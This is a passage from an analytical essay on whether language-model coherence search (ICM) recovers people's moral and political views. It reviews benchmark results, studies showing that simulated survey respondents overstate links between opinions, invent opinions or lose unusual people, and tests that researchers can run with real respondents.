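Alizadeh and colleagues asked models about morality more directly. One of their items is the claim "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and they don't mention in the prompt what any group believes. They tested four base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on samples from three datasets.

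The first dataset, Norm Bank, comes from *Can Machines Learn Morality?* by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021). They gathered 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers to train a model, Delphi, to predict what people find acceptable. Many of the situations came from advice columns and Reddit. For the True-or-False items, they took rules that workers had written and used software to generate the opposites. For example, workers wrote that it is kind to protect other people's feelings, and the software generated the claim that it is rude to do so. Jiang and colleagues stress that the dataset describes people's judgements, mainly in the United States, and is not meant as an endorsement of them.

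On a sample of 2,024 of these items, ICM's labels were right at least 81% of the time for every model. Without examples, the smaller Llama model did slightly better than chance, and the larger one reached about 75%. Three of the four models did slightly better after training on their own ICM labels than after training on human labels.

Contradiction rules can't have helped much here, because a random sample of that size, from about 478,000 items, would contain only about four pairs of a rule and its reverse. The models must have picked up a general sense of what people approve of, which is an achievement without human labels.

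ICM's result is less impressive when compared with results from models trained on many human labels. Delphi trained on about 400,000 items of this kind, along with many others, and got 98% of new ones right. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 82% with 30 labelled examples in its prompt. The comparison is rough because the samples differed, but ICM seems to have replaced only a small set of human labels.

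In a longer version of their paper, Alizadeh and colleagues also tried to train an assistant this way. They used 4,000 ICM labels to train a reward model, which then labelled the rest of about 199,000 examples. The final reward model was right 71% to 75% of the time, close to one trained on human labels. The assistant trained with this model won 71.7% of comparisons against the assistant trained with human labels. The margin is surprising because the reward model was no more accurate than the one trained on human labels, and the paper doesn't specify who or what judged the comparisons.

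### What the ETHICS benchmark leaves out

Their second dataset, ETHICS, comes from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It covers several moral theories, and Alizadeh and colleagues took 1,024 items from each of four parts. The commonsense items ask whether an act was clearly wrong, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog. The deontology items, which concern duties, ask whether an excuse is reasonable, and the justice items ask whether someone deserves a certain treatment. The utilitarian items ask which of two experiences is more pleasant. Some of the results were:

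| Items | Base model | No examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 70B | just under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 70B | 76% | 82% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

The high scores come from items on which people agree. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out moral dilemmas. They asked workers to write clear cases and to avoid subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. They kept a commonsense, deontology or justice item only if at least four of five other workers agreed on its label, and a longer story from Reddit only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

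The rule of four out of five is weaker than it sounds, because five random people would still divide four to one or five to nothing 38% of the time on an item that split the public evenly. But the writers were already aiming for clear cases, so few evenly split items would have reached this stage. Workers in India later agreed with 93.9% of the labels on the short commonsense items, which shows that few of them were controversial, even outside the English-speaking countries they came from.

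A search for coherence should do well on items about poisoned dogs and neglected duties, because nearly everyone who writes about these topics takes the same side, which gives a base model a clear pattern to find. There is no such pattern for assisted dying, where two opposite sets of judgements can each be coherent and popular.

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 contested stories on which Reddit users were almost evenly divided. ICM would be worth testing on these. They have no gold labels, but researchers could check whether the search was less confident on them than on the clear cases. The models of 2020 were poor at this. Given one contested and one clear story, the best of them rated the contested one as more uncertain only 69% of the time.

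### Why the utilitarian results were weak

The utilitarian items hardly require a model to weigh consequences for many people, though Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores to the difficulty of doing so. In one item, both stories describe an afternoon of hide-and-seek with the narrator's younger brother. He giggles in one and gets tired enough for a nap in the other, and the model must decide which is more pleasant for the narrator.

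Disagreement between people is a better explanation. Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) built a Japanese dataset, *JETHICS*, by the same method and measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.18 for the utilitarian items and between 0.59 and 0.78 for everything else. Takeshita and Rzepka think people differed because each judged by their own idea of well-being. The English dataset also had a looser filter for the utilitarian items, requiring agreement from only a majority of seven workers, while other items required four out of five.

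The prompt may have made matters worse. In Alizadeh and colleagues' example, the question is which statement is more "useful", but the claim that follows is that one is more "pleasant". An afternoon that ends in a nap might be more useful to an exhausted babysitter but less pleasant.

Still, disagreement can't fully explain the result, because models can learn these labels. After training on human labels, the best small model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020 ranked 82% of pairs correctly on their ordinary test set. Mistral, with ICM, reached 60%. ICM learns each label from the others, and here the other labels may be less informative. Knowing that most people would rather play with a giggling child than a sleepy one doesn't help much in predicting whether they would rather have their mother text them during a date or come along. In the trial's data, ICM was weakest on the items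 closest to personal preference.

### The same rights for 213 groups

The last test also comes from Jiang and colleagues. It pairs each of 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with each of 213 groups of people, which makes 8,094 claims. One claim is that homeless people have the right to own property. Jiang and colleagues assume that everyone should have every right, and count any denial as bias. Base models made errors on 12.0% of the claims and chat models on 9.9%, compared with 4.1% for ICM. The improvement was smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

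Fewer denials of rights are welcome, but this test suits a search for coherence unusually well because the correct label depends only on the right, not on the group. For each right, the benchmark contains 213 claims that are identical except for the group, so the labels on the other claims make an exception for one group improbable. ICM would tend to remove that exception whether it reflected a prejudice or a real difference.

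Some of the differences are real. The claim that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country is false in practice, but the benchmark marks False as an error. Jiang and colleagues recognise this tension and included a second wording, in which each group "should have" the right. All the models did better with that wording. However, every claim is then correct, including the claims that people "should not" suffer abuses. A search that labelled everything True, as ICM did on Alpaca without its contradiction rules, would therefore get a perfect score.

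### Whose values the trials recovered

"Ruth's values" could mean three things, and Mahbub and colleagues' trial provides evidence about one of them, the most common answer in her group. The evidence that a large model can infer that answer is fairly good for well-documented groups and weaker for other groups.

Norm Bank and ETHICS also measure common opinion, although their prompts don't name a group. On most of their items, the three meanings give the same answer. Ruth is probably disposed to condemn feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, most people would condemn it, and she would presumably still condemn it after reflection. A high score therefore can't show which of the three the method has found. The answers differ on subjects such as welfare and taxes, but ETHICS leaves out such subjects. The human-rights test has a standard that goes beyond common opinion, but the researchers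 chose it in advance, and no respondent reached it by reflecting.

Neither trial started from one person's answers, so the search was never tested on someone who said Yes in March and No in September, or who wanted more spent on the poor but less on welfare. Neither trial used an individual's considered view as a gold label. Mahbub and colleagues list modelling individual users as future work.

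## Spotting opinions that the method has distorted or invented

Both trials scored labels one at a time against common opinion. A set of labels can score well this way and still misrepresent people, by overstating how closely their opinions are linked or by attributing to them opinions they don't have. Most of the evidence on these errors comes from research on simulated respondents, in which a model receives a description of a person and answers a survey as that person.

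None of these studies ran ICM, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They are relevant because their simulations, like ICM's search, rely on links between opinions that a model learned from text. However, they mostly used assistant models, while ICM takes its labels from a base model, which may link opinions more loosely.

### Opinions linked too tightly

Bang, Kim and Min measured over-constraint directly in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real people who had taken one of three American surveys, then had the models answer the same questions. One survey had 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most of its respondents answered them again ten days later.

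The simulated opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as the real ones, depending on the model and the survey. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratios were close to 1. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, produced the most extreme results. Within each party, the people it simulated differed from one another less than half as much as real members did.

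A ratio of 4.6 is possible only because real correlations are low. If real opinions on two evenly split issues correlated at 0.2, the simulated ones would correlate at 0.92. One answer would then predict the other 96% of the time instead of 60%.

Bang and colleagues tried to make the answers more varied by adding randomness, telling the model to avoid party stereotypes, and giving each simulated person a life story. On Qwen, an open model, these changes loosened the links between answers mostly by making the simulated people answer erratically. Real respondents switched sides of the scale on 8.1% of questions when asked again after ten days, while simulated ones did so on 15% to 18% when asked twice.

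The researchers then sharpened the answers to make them more consistent, raising the probability of each simulated person's most likely answer. This can strengthen the correlation between answers to different questions. For example, suppose every simulated Democrat has a 60% chance of saying Yes to each of two questions, every Republican has a 40% chance, and the parties are the same size. A person's two answers match 52% of the time, so their correlation is only 0.04. With full sharpening, every Democrat says Yes twice and every Republican says No twice, so the correlation rises to 1 even though nobody's most likely answers have changed.

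These are the results for Qwen on the survey with 14 questions, after the researchers had adjusted each party's totals to match real ones:

| Respondents | Correlation error | Consistency when asked again (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| A second sample of real people | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Simulated from demographic descriptions | 1.65 | 0.52 |
| The same, with sharpened answers | 2.54 | 0.94 |
| With stable deviations and sharpened answers | 1.68 | 0.95 |

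The correlation error combines the differences between simulated and real correlations over all 91 pairs of questions. An error of 1.65 means that a typical correlation is off by about 0.17, and an error of 2.54 means about 0.27.

The stable deviations in the last row are fixed departures from what people with similar politics usually think. For example, one simulated strong Democrat was noticeably more conservative than like-minded people on taxes and more liberal on regulating banks. Respondents who followed politics closely got no deviations, and those who rarely followed it got many. Adding these deviations reduced the error from 2.54 to 1.68 at about the same level of consistency. The unsharpened respondents had a slightly lower error, 1.65, but they were only about half as consistent as real people.

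On another open model, Gemma, sharpening barely changed the error, which rose from 2.64 to 2.71, probably because Gemma's simulated people were already about as consistent as real ones. The deviations lowered the error to 1.84. So sharpening can cause or increase over-constraint, but some models produce a lot of it without sharpening.

Sharpening is similar to coherence search, but it treats each question separately, while ICM chooses each label in light of all the others. Both turn a modest leaning into a definite answer. ICM also rewards answers for fitting together, and I would be surprised if that weakened the correlations between answers. The direct test would be to run ICM on many individuals and compare the correlations.

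Several other studies from 2026 found similar distortions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, looked at Americans' confidence in banks. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% among simulated ones. They simulated only about 100 people per question, but even with a sample that small and seven political categories, chance alone would produce a figure of about 6%, far below 67%.

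In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) found that models exaggerated the links between philosophers' specialities and their views. In a large survey of the profession, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' responses, the gap averaged 69 points.

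Models also exaggerate links outside politics. In three surveys about false claims, the correlation between people's belief in a claim and their willingness to share it ranged from 0.34 to 0.61. Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, found a stronger correlation among simulated respondents. Real people share things for other reasons, such as amusement. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees. Seven indirect effects, in which one attitude influences another through a third, were absent among the employees, but the simulated employees showed four of them.

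Other evidence is more favourable. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how far they agreed with 64 statements, then had GPT-4o predict each answer from one other answer. The correlations between statements in its predictions tracked the real ones well (r = 0.77), even for statements on quite different subjects, so it mostly predicted correctly which opinions go together and in which direction.

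The model's correlations were too extreme, with many near −1 or 1, while the real ones ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. This is partly because Ma and Powell calculated the correlation for each pair of statements from just five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. If those predictions are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, the correlation is 0.89, even though they all stay close to the middle. The study is therefore better evidence that the model ranks links correctly than that it overstates their strength.

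Someone who has run a search on many people can check for over-constraint by comparing the correlations among the finished labels with those in a survey of the same population. Someone who has only Ruth's labels can't calculate correlations, but can count how many of the answers that the search changed moved towards her party's position. If most of them did, the search may have distorted her opinions, although correcting a committed partisan's careless answers would also mostly move them towards the party's position.

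### People who disappear from correct totals

Bang and colleagues' simulated parties had the right totals on every question, but the links between answers to different questions were wrong. Totals can also be right when a large part of the public is missing.

Suppose 100 people split evenly on each of two issues, and the correlation between their answers is 0.2, so that 60 hold matching views and 40 hold mixed ones. An analyst knows each person's first answer and has to fill in the second. The most likely second answer is always the one that matches the first.

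| | Real public | Likeliest second answer | Second answer drawn at random, 60% matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| No to both | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Mixed views | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Second answers correct | – | 60 | 52 on average |

Giving everyone the most likely answer keeps both totals at 50 and gets 60 people right. It also erases the mixed views of the other 40 and raises the correlation from 0.2 to 1. With ten yes-or-no questions, filling in nine from the first this way would leave only two of the 1,024 possible sets of answers.

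Drawing the second answers at random, in the right proportions, restores the mixed views but gives many of them to the wrong people, so only 52 answers are correct on average. An analyst who wants the most correct guesses should therefore fill in the answers differently from one who wants a realistic public. Bang and colleagues' deviations are also random, so they can produce a realistic public that includes people like Ruth, but an analyst can't use them to find out what Ruth herself thinks about taxes.

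Specifying deviations on some issues also doesn't correct the opinions on others. When the researchers specified deviations for three of the five topics, opinions on the other two were still about 1.5 times as correlated with the rest as real opinions are, the same as with no deviations.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a way to detect whether a simulated survey sample leaves out some kinds of people. They took 100 questions from each of two American surveys and, for each real respondent, found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers. They then took the distance within which 95% of real respondents had a simulated match, and divided it by the equivalent distance for matches between real people. A score of 1 means the simulated sample covers the public as well as a second real sample would. Higher scores mean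 that some people have no close simulated match.

| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same, with totals corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of totals and correlations | 1.04 | 1.09 |

In this main test, the language models covered real people less well than a program that ignored every link between questions. Correcting the totals narrowed the gap but did not close it. The two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. Still, a user who checked only the totals would have rated the program that ignored links as perfect and would not have noticed that its respondents were unlike real people.

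Generating more respondents is a poor remedy. When Kumagae and Kaneko used three of the models to simulate 10,000 people for every 100 real ones, the scores on the World Values Survey still ranged from 1.09 to 1.13. Some models simulated people whose answers clustered around typical combinations. Others also produced combinations unlike those of any real respondent, at least on the election survey.

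*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated respondents' answers varied much less than real answers in the World Values Survey, with a standard deviation only about 24% as large. For homosexuality, the figure was about 70%, perhaps because the models had learned that Singapore is divided over it.

The models may not guess typical people's answers accurately enough to justify losing the unusual people. Chen and colleagues compared four models with a simple lookup, which gives each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On American attitudes, the best model only tied with the lookup, at 59% correct. On values across 63 countries, models that had to give a single answer did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup.

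Checking correlations alone isn't enough either. Shi and Haupt trained a small Llama model on real philosophers' answers, which brought the overall pattern of its correlations closer to the real one. But the model gave every philosopher the same answer on 15 questions. A question that everyone answers alike has no correlation with any other, so checking correlations doesn't reveal this problem.

The most direct sign that the method has lost people is that some combinations of answers are rarer in its results than in a real survey. In the invented public, anyone who counted the people with mixed views would find none instead of 40. Checking this requires individual survey records, because published totals don't show how each person combined their answers.

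### Groups forced to be consistent

When the labels describe a group's majority views, removing a contradiction can make them less accurate. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied this problem, which also arises in courts and committees. Here is a version with three voters, who all accept that the deficit will fall only if the government raises more in taxes or cuts spending:

| | Lower the deficit? | Raise more in taxes? | Cut spending? |
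|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carol | No | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | No | No |

Each voter is consistent. Ana would lower the deficit by raising taxes, Ben would lower it by cutting spending, and Carol would leave everything alone. A majority therefore wants a lower deficit, but a majority also rejects each way of getting one. These majority opinions conflict because the voters disagree about how to lower the deficit.

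Any consistent set of labels gets at least one of these majorities wrong. Exactly three consistent sets get only one wrong, and they match the views of Ana, Ben and Carol. Choosing one of those sets means treating one voter's views as the whole group's. The same thing happens in a public of 100 with 34 people like Ana, 33 like Ben and 33 like Carol, where each majority is about two to one.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes produce inconsistent or incomplete group judgements if it accepts any consistent views that members may hold, treats all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. A committee can avoid this by giving up one of these conditions. For example, it can vote only on taxes and spending and deduce its position on the deficit. Ana, Ben and Carol's committee would then leave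 the deficit as it is, although two of its three members want it lower.

A committee that has to act may reasonably accept this, but someone reporting public opinion doesn't need to. Mahbub and colleagues counted the majority answer as correct, so by their standard the correct labels for this group would be the contradictory ones. A coherence search would choose a consistent set instead. If the model's training text often pairs concern about the deficit with spending cuts, the search might well choose Ben's views and show majority support for cuts, even though two thirds of the group oppose them.

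Contradiction rules that cover only two claims are safer. If more than half of a group accepts one claim and more than half accepts another, at least one person must accept both. So if every member is consistent, two majority opinions can't contradict each other. ICM's pairwise rules would not force this error, but a rule written to catch the three-way contradiction in Ruth's budget answers could if it were applied to her party, even though it is sound for Ruth herself.

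A user can spot the problem by having the program record every label it changes to satisfy a rule, then comparing those labels with the group's actual totals. If a change reverses a clear majority, the rule has probably forced the group to be consistent in a way that only its individual members need to be.

### Opinions on laws that don't exist

Around 1980, George Bishop and his co-authors asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. The share fell to one in ten or fewer when the interviewer offered the option of saying they hadn't thought much about it.

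Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real but obscure bills. In 1995, the *Washington Post* asked about the Public Affairs Act again, for its supposed twentieth anniversary, and 43% of respondents gave an opinion on repealing it. Some versions of the question said that President Clinton wanted repeal and others said that Republicans in Congress did, and respondents tended to side with their own party.

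These answers aren't purely random. Bishop and his co-authors thought that people who didn't recognise the act fell back on general attitudes, such as how far they trusted the government. Such an answer reflects the person's outlook but not a view of the act, so it is a nonattitude on the question asked, even if it is consistent with everything else the person has said.

A search that must label every item will do the same thing. Suppose a user adds the claim that Ruth would repeal the Public Affairs Act. The program must label it True or False. The prompt already includes Ruth's opposition to a bigger Social Security, and American writers who want to repeal things often want less government, so the model might give True a probability of 0.7 (an invented figure). The program records True, as it would if the probability were 0.51, and adds that label to the prompt as evidence about her other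 views.

ICM can leave an item unlabelled, but that offers little protection, because the user then trains or prompts a model with the finished labels, and that model will answer any question it gets. A user could add "no opinion" as a third label, as a pollster would. But people who have no opinion on a subject rarely write about it, so the model would have little text from which to learn when that label applies.

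Shi and Haupt's data suggest that models answer too often. The 277 philosophers had answered only 19% of the 100 questions, apparently because they skipped subjects outside their expertise. The models simulating them gave usable answers to between 36% and 70%. A model simulating a philosopher of biology may therefore state a view on the metaphysics of statues when the real philosopher has no settled one.

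Models can also invent disagreements between groups. Chen and colleagues looked for questions on which real groups differed by ten percentage points or less but simulated groups differed by 25 or more. On the World Values Survey, this happened in up to 41% of the comparisons. When asked whether people or the government should be responsible for providing for everyone, real people with different levels of education differed by less than five points, but one model simulated a gap of 74 points. The 41% is probably too high, because only the simulated samples were small, and the gap between the highest and lowest groups tends to look bigger in a small sample. However, a gap of 74 points is much too large for sample size to explain.

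A user can test for invented opinions by planting a few fictitious laws among the real items. Any label the search gives these laws is invented, so if their labels get probabilities as high as those for real issues, high confidence doesn't show that anyone holds the opinion. There is reason to expect this, since the methods Canavan and colleagues tested were about as confident on political claims as on maths.

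### Overreacting to the wording

Someone with no firm opinion can take one from the question, and simulated people seem to do this far more than real people. Bang and colleagues repeated an experiment in which people read a news item about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before saying how much the government should spend in several areas. The item shifted opinion on its own subject by an average of 0.10 standard deviations among real people and 0.64 among people simulated with Qwen.

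If opinion follows a bell curve and starts evenly split, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations takes support from 50% to 54%, and a shift of 0.64 takes it to 74%. An analyst relying on the simulation would conclude that one news item can create a landslide. Gemma's simulated people moved by 0.45. Stable deviations reduced the shifts to between 0.31 and 0.48, depending on the model and the processing. These shifts are still at least three times too large.

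The models did better at predicting which items would move opinion on which subjects. For Qwen, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.85. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) reports the same correlation for GPT-4 simulations of 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects. A simulation may therefore be good at predicting which of two wordings will have the larger effect, even when its estimate of the size is poor. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which predicted effects correlated strongly with real ones but were systematically too large.

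In a coherence search, a slanted item can get a slanted label, which then influences the labels of related items. Running the search again with reworded items would show which labels depend on the wording. Some sensitivity is realistic, because people respond to wording too. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore compare changes in a model's answers with changes in real people's answers, and count too little change as an error as well as too much.

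Changes that don't alter the question are easier to judge. Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options. On the American survey, this changed about 10% of two models' predictions, while running the same prompt again changed 1% to 3%. On the World Values Survey, the reversal changed 14% of one model's predictions and 23% of the other's. If Ruth's label on housing changes when "No" comes before "Yes", that label shouldn't go into a record of her values.

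## Testing the results with the people concerned

Reversing the answer options or comparing labels with a survey can reveal a bad label, but neither provides new evidence from Ruth. A researcher who can still reach her and a few hundred other respondents can do better by asking them more questions. Seeing a proposed correction may change people's later answers, so the researcher must first run every test that needs answers unaffected by it.

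### Asking again

The researcher should begin by repeating some of the questions, hidden among similar ones as in Jenke and King's surveys. The repeats show how often people change their answers, but not why. This rate limits how accurately any method can predict single answers. If 23% of answers change when a question is repeated, the limit is somewhere between 77% and 87%.

People's moral judgements are also unstable. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed, for example, in how long they had been on the waiting list and how many years of life they would gain. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered 60 of these questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled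 so that the repetition was harder to notice.

On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided them, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any pair. Jenke and King's 23% instead measures how often answers changed between two askings. Converted to that measure, the divisive pairs have an instability of roughly 20%.

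On all three divisive pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual one, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause of the departures. People also wavered more when their other choices implied that they saw the two patients as about equally deserving. This is a problem for inferring values, because answers to close calls reveal the most about how a person trades waiting time against years of life but are also the least reliable.

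Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed 80% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73% of the time. This gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than one another, because each model in the same-person comparison was fitted to a single noisy session, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even for a simulated respondent who always followed a fixed rule, models from two sessions agreed only 89% of the time.

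*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. The true figures may be higher, because about two thirds of those who passed the attention checks didn't complete three sessions, and those people may have been less consistent.

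### Changing the words

Next, the researcher should reword the questions, give each version to a random part of the sample, and run the search separately on each version. Some labels will change along with people's answers, which is a framing effect. Others may change even though people's answers hardly do, in which case the problem is in the model. Giving the same people both versions, with a long gap in between, also helps to identify the consistent choosers.

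None of this establishes which wording is right, and it tests only the wordings that somebody thought of. Ruth might give the same answer to five versions of the housing question and a different answer to a sixth that mentions rents.

### Predicting one person's answers

The trials on opinions scored the search against what groups think. To test whether it recovers individual views, a researcher can hide a fifth of each person's answers, have the method fill them in from the rest, and count how many it gets right. The researcher must not use the hidden answers to choose the settings, the prompt or the contradiction rules.

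The score means little without simple methods to compare it with. One is to give everybody the most popular answer in the whole sample, and another is to give them the most popular answer in their party. These are invented results for a set of questions with an instability of 23%:

| Method | Hidden answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most popular answer overall | 60% |
| Most popular answer in the person's party | 66% |
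| Coherence search | 69% |
| Best possible | 77% to 87% |

The search beats guessing by nine points, but six of those come from knowing the person's party. The search itself adds three of the 11 to 21 points that were still available. Real methods may add less, since the best language model Chen and colleagues tried on American attitudes only matched a lookup based on demographics.

Corrections can be good even when the score is low, so the researcher should test them separately. The search uses only the March answers and changes some of them, and the researcher can then check those changes against the September answers. If people give their usual answer 87% of the time, a correction that undoes a slip will match the September answer 87% of the time, and one that replaces the person's usual answer will match it only 13% of the time. In an invented case where 35% of the corrections match,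 about 30% of all the corrections undid slips and the other 70% replaced people's usual answers. The original March answers to those questions would have matched the September answers 65% of the time.

This is probably the most useful test in the procedure, because it checks the corrections without revealing them to anyone. But it assumes that people have a usual answer. Someone with no opinion will match any correction half the time, and someone who really changed their mind over the summer will make a bad correction look good.

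### Comparing the links between issues

The correlations among the finished labels should resemble those among real respondents' answers, but they needn't be identical. Random errors weaken correlations, so a method that removed only noise would make them stronger. The correlation without those errors can be estimated by dividing the correlation between two answers by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If two answers correlate at 0.2 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the opinions behind them correlate at about 0.4. Labels that correlate at 0.4 may therefore be better than the raw answers, but a correlation of 0.8 shows over-constraint.

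Links between opinions can also be too weak. Bang and colleagues tried a program that used no language model and drew each answer independently from the real totals for the person's party. On one of their surveys, the links it produced between unrelated issues were only about half as strong as the real ones. Party therefore doesn't explain all the links between people's opinions, and a good method should recover some of the rest.

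This check concerns the public as a whole. A method could get every correlation right and still attribute Ruth's views to her neighbour.

### Letting people decline

When George Bishop asked people about a fictitious law, fewer gave a view if they could decline. The researcher should therefore ask some of the questions again with "no opinion" and "it depends" among the answers, then check whether the search's confidence was any lower for the people who chose them.

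Some people who choose "no opinion" do have a view, so a follow-up question is worth asking. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that offering "no opinion" didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and that people who put little effort into a survey were more likely to choose it. When asked, Ruth might say that it depends on where the housing is, because private builders do well in the suburbs but won't build anything cheap in the city. That opinion is more detailed than True or False, and a program that can record only those two answers would lose it.

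Indifference can also make a person's answers inconsistent. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who sees two patients as equally deserving could choose differently on different days while following the same policy.

### Showing people the corrections

The researcher should wait until this stage to show Ruth what the search would change. She would see both answers on a screen, with no sign of which one the program would select, and choose the one that better represents her view. She should also be able to keep both answers despite the apparent conflict, or say that the two questions differ.

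Many people will agree to a change just because somebody suggested it. To measure this, the researcher can mix in random corrections, which propose the opposite of an answer the search did not change. Neither Ruth nor the interviewer should know which corrections are random.

Suppose people accept 70% of the real corrections and 55% of the random ones. They would have accepted most of that 70% whatever the search had proposed, so only the difference of 15 points is evidence for the method. In a small study, even that difference is uncertain. With 200 corrections of each kind, chance could move it by about nine points in either direction. With 50 of each, chance could move it by about 19 points, so the method might have contributed nothing.

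The random corrections must also be plausible. If many of them propose that Ruth approves of something nearly everyone condemns, she will reject them easily and the search will look better than it is. The random corrections should match the real ones in how popular the proposed answer is and how often people waver on the question. A tougher comparison would be to propose the majority view in each person's party. If people accepted 68% of those proposals, the search's acceptance rate would be only two points higher.

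### Whether people want to be consistent

No one has yet run this test on a coherence search, but economists have run similar ones on choices between gambles. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) worked with 110 people, mostly students, who could win real money. They first asked whether participants wanted certain rules to make choices for them. One such rule is that anyone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. About 85% wanted rules like this, while only about 10% wanted reversed versions, which would pick B from A and B.

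The participants then made choices that were likely to break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. The researchers showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Of 468 conflicts with the sensible rules, people resolved 47% by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13% by dropping the rule. They left 37% unresolved.

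The reversed rules act as a control, much as the random corrections would. When people had endorsed a reversed rule and broken it, they changed their choices to fit it 20% of the time. So 27 of the 47 points reflect something about the sensible rules, and the rest could come from a general willingness to comply. The few people who endorsed reversed rules may have been unusually suggestible or confused, but the figures were similar among people who had endorsed both versions of a rule, at 40% for the sensible version and 19% for the reversed one.

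The difference shrinks, or disappears, in other samples:

| Study | Changed choices to fit the sensible rule | Changed choices to fit the reversed rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, laboratory, six rules | 47% | 20% | 27 points |
| Nielsen and Rehbeck, online, one complicated rule | 31% | 31% | none |
| Bayle and colleagues, online, the rule about A, B and C | 21% | 7% | 14 points |

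The last row comes from *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), which repeated the experiment with 451 people. Its figures are averages per person, while those in the other rows are shares of all conflicts. The paper also reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time and found a clear difference for only two of the six rules. One was transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. For some of the remaining rules, there was too little data to say much; the reversed version of one, for example, produced only seven conflicts.

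The complicated rule in the online study concerns gambles mixed with other gambles. Its null result is more informative because there were hundreds of conflicts on each side. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise a mistake when the rule is hard to follow, even if they have endorsed that rule. If so, corrections to Ruth's answers need a plain explanation, not a long chain of reasoning from 40 other labels.

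In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people about concrete choices rather than abstract rules. They had 596 students make hypothetical investments for retirement, presenting what was in effect the same choice in several ways. When a student's choices differed, the researchers showed the two side by side and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Among the 237 students who came back for a second session some weeks later, 46.0% of these conflicts ended with a consistent pair. The researchers also asked students to reconsider pairs that were already consistent, and the students changed only 1.9% of those. This suggests that being asked to reconsider doesn't by itself make people change their choices. It is a weaker control than random corrections, though, because nobody was suggesting a change.

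By the end of the second session, the share of possible conflicts that occurred had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%. On average, the students ended up about as cautious with money as they began, as one would expect if their revisions mostly removed random errors. They broke one rule about 14% of the time at both the start and the end. This was apparently the rule that a safe investment someone has already turned down shouldn't affect their later choices, and for some students, breaking it may reflect a real preference.

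Consistency increased much more than stability did. If the students had been uncovering settled preferences, their revised choices in the two sessions should have agreed much better than their original ones, but agreement rose only from 68.1% to 72.2%. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which limits how far their choices could agree. Even among those who faced the same sums, though, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%. Evidently, people can make their choices more consistent on two occasions and still end up with different choices.

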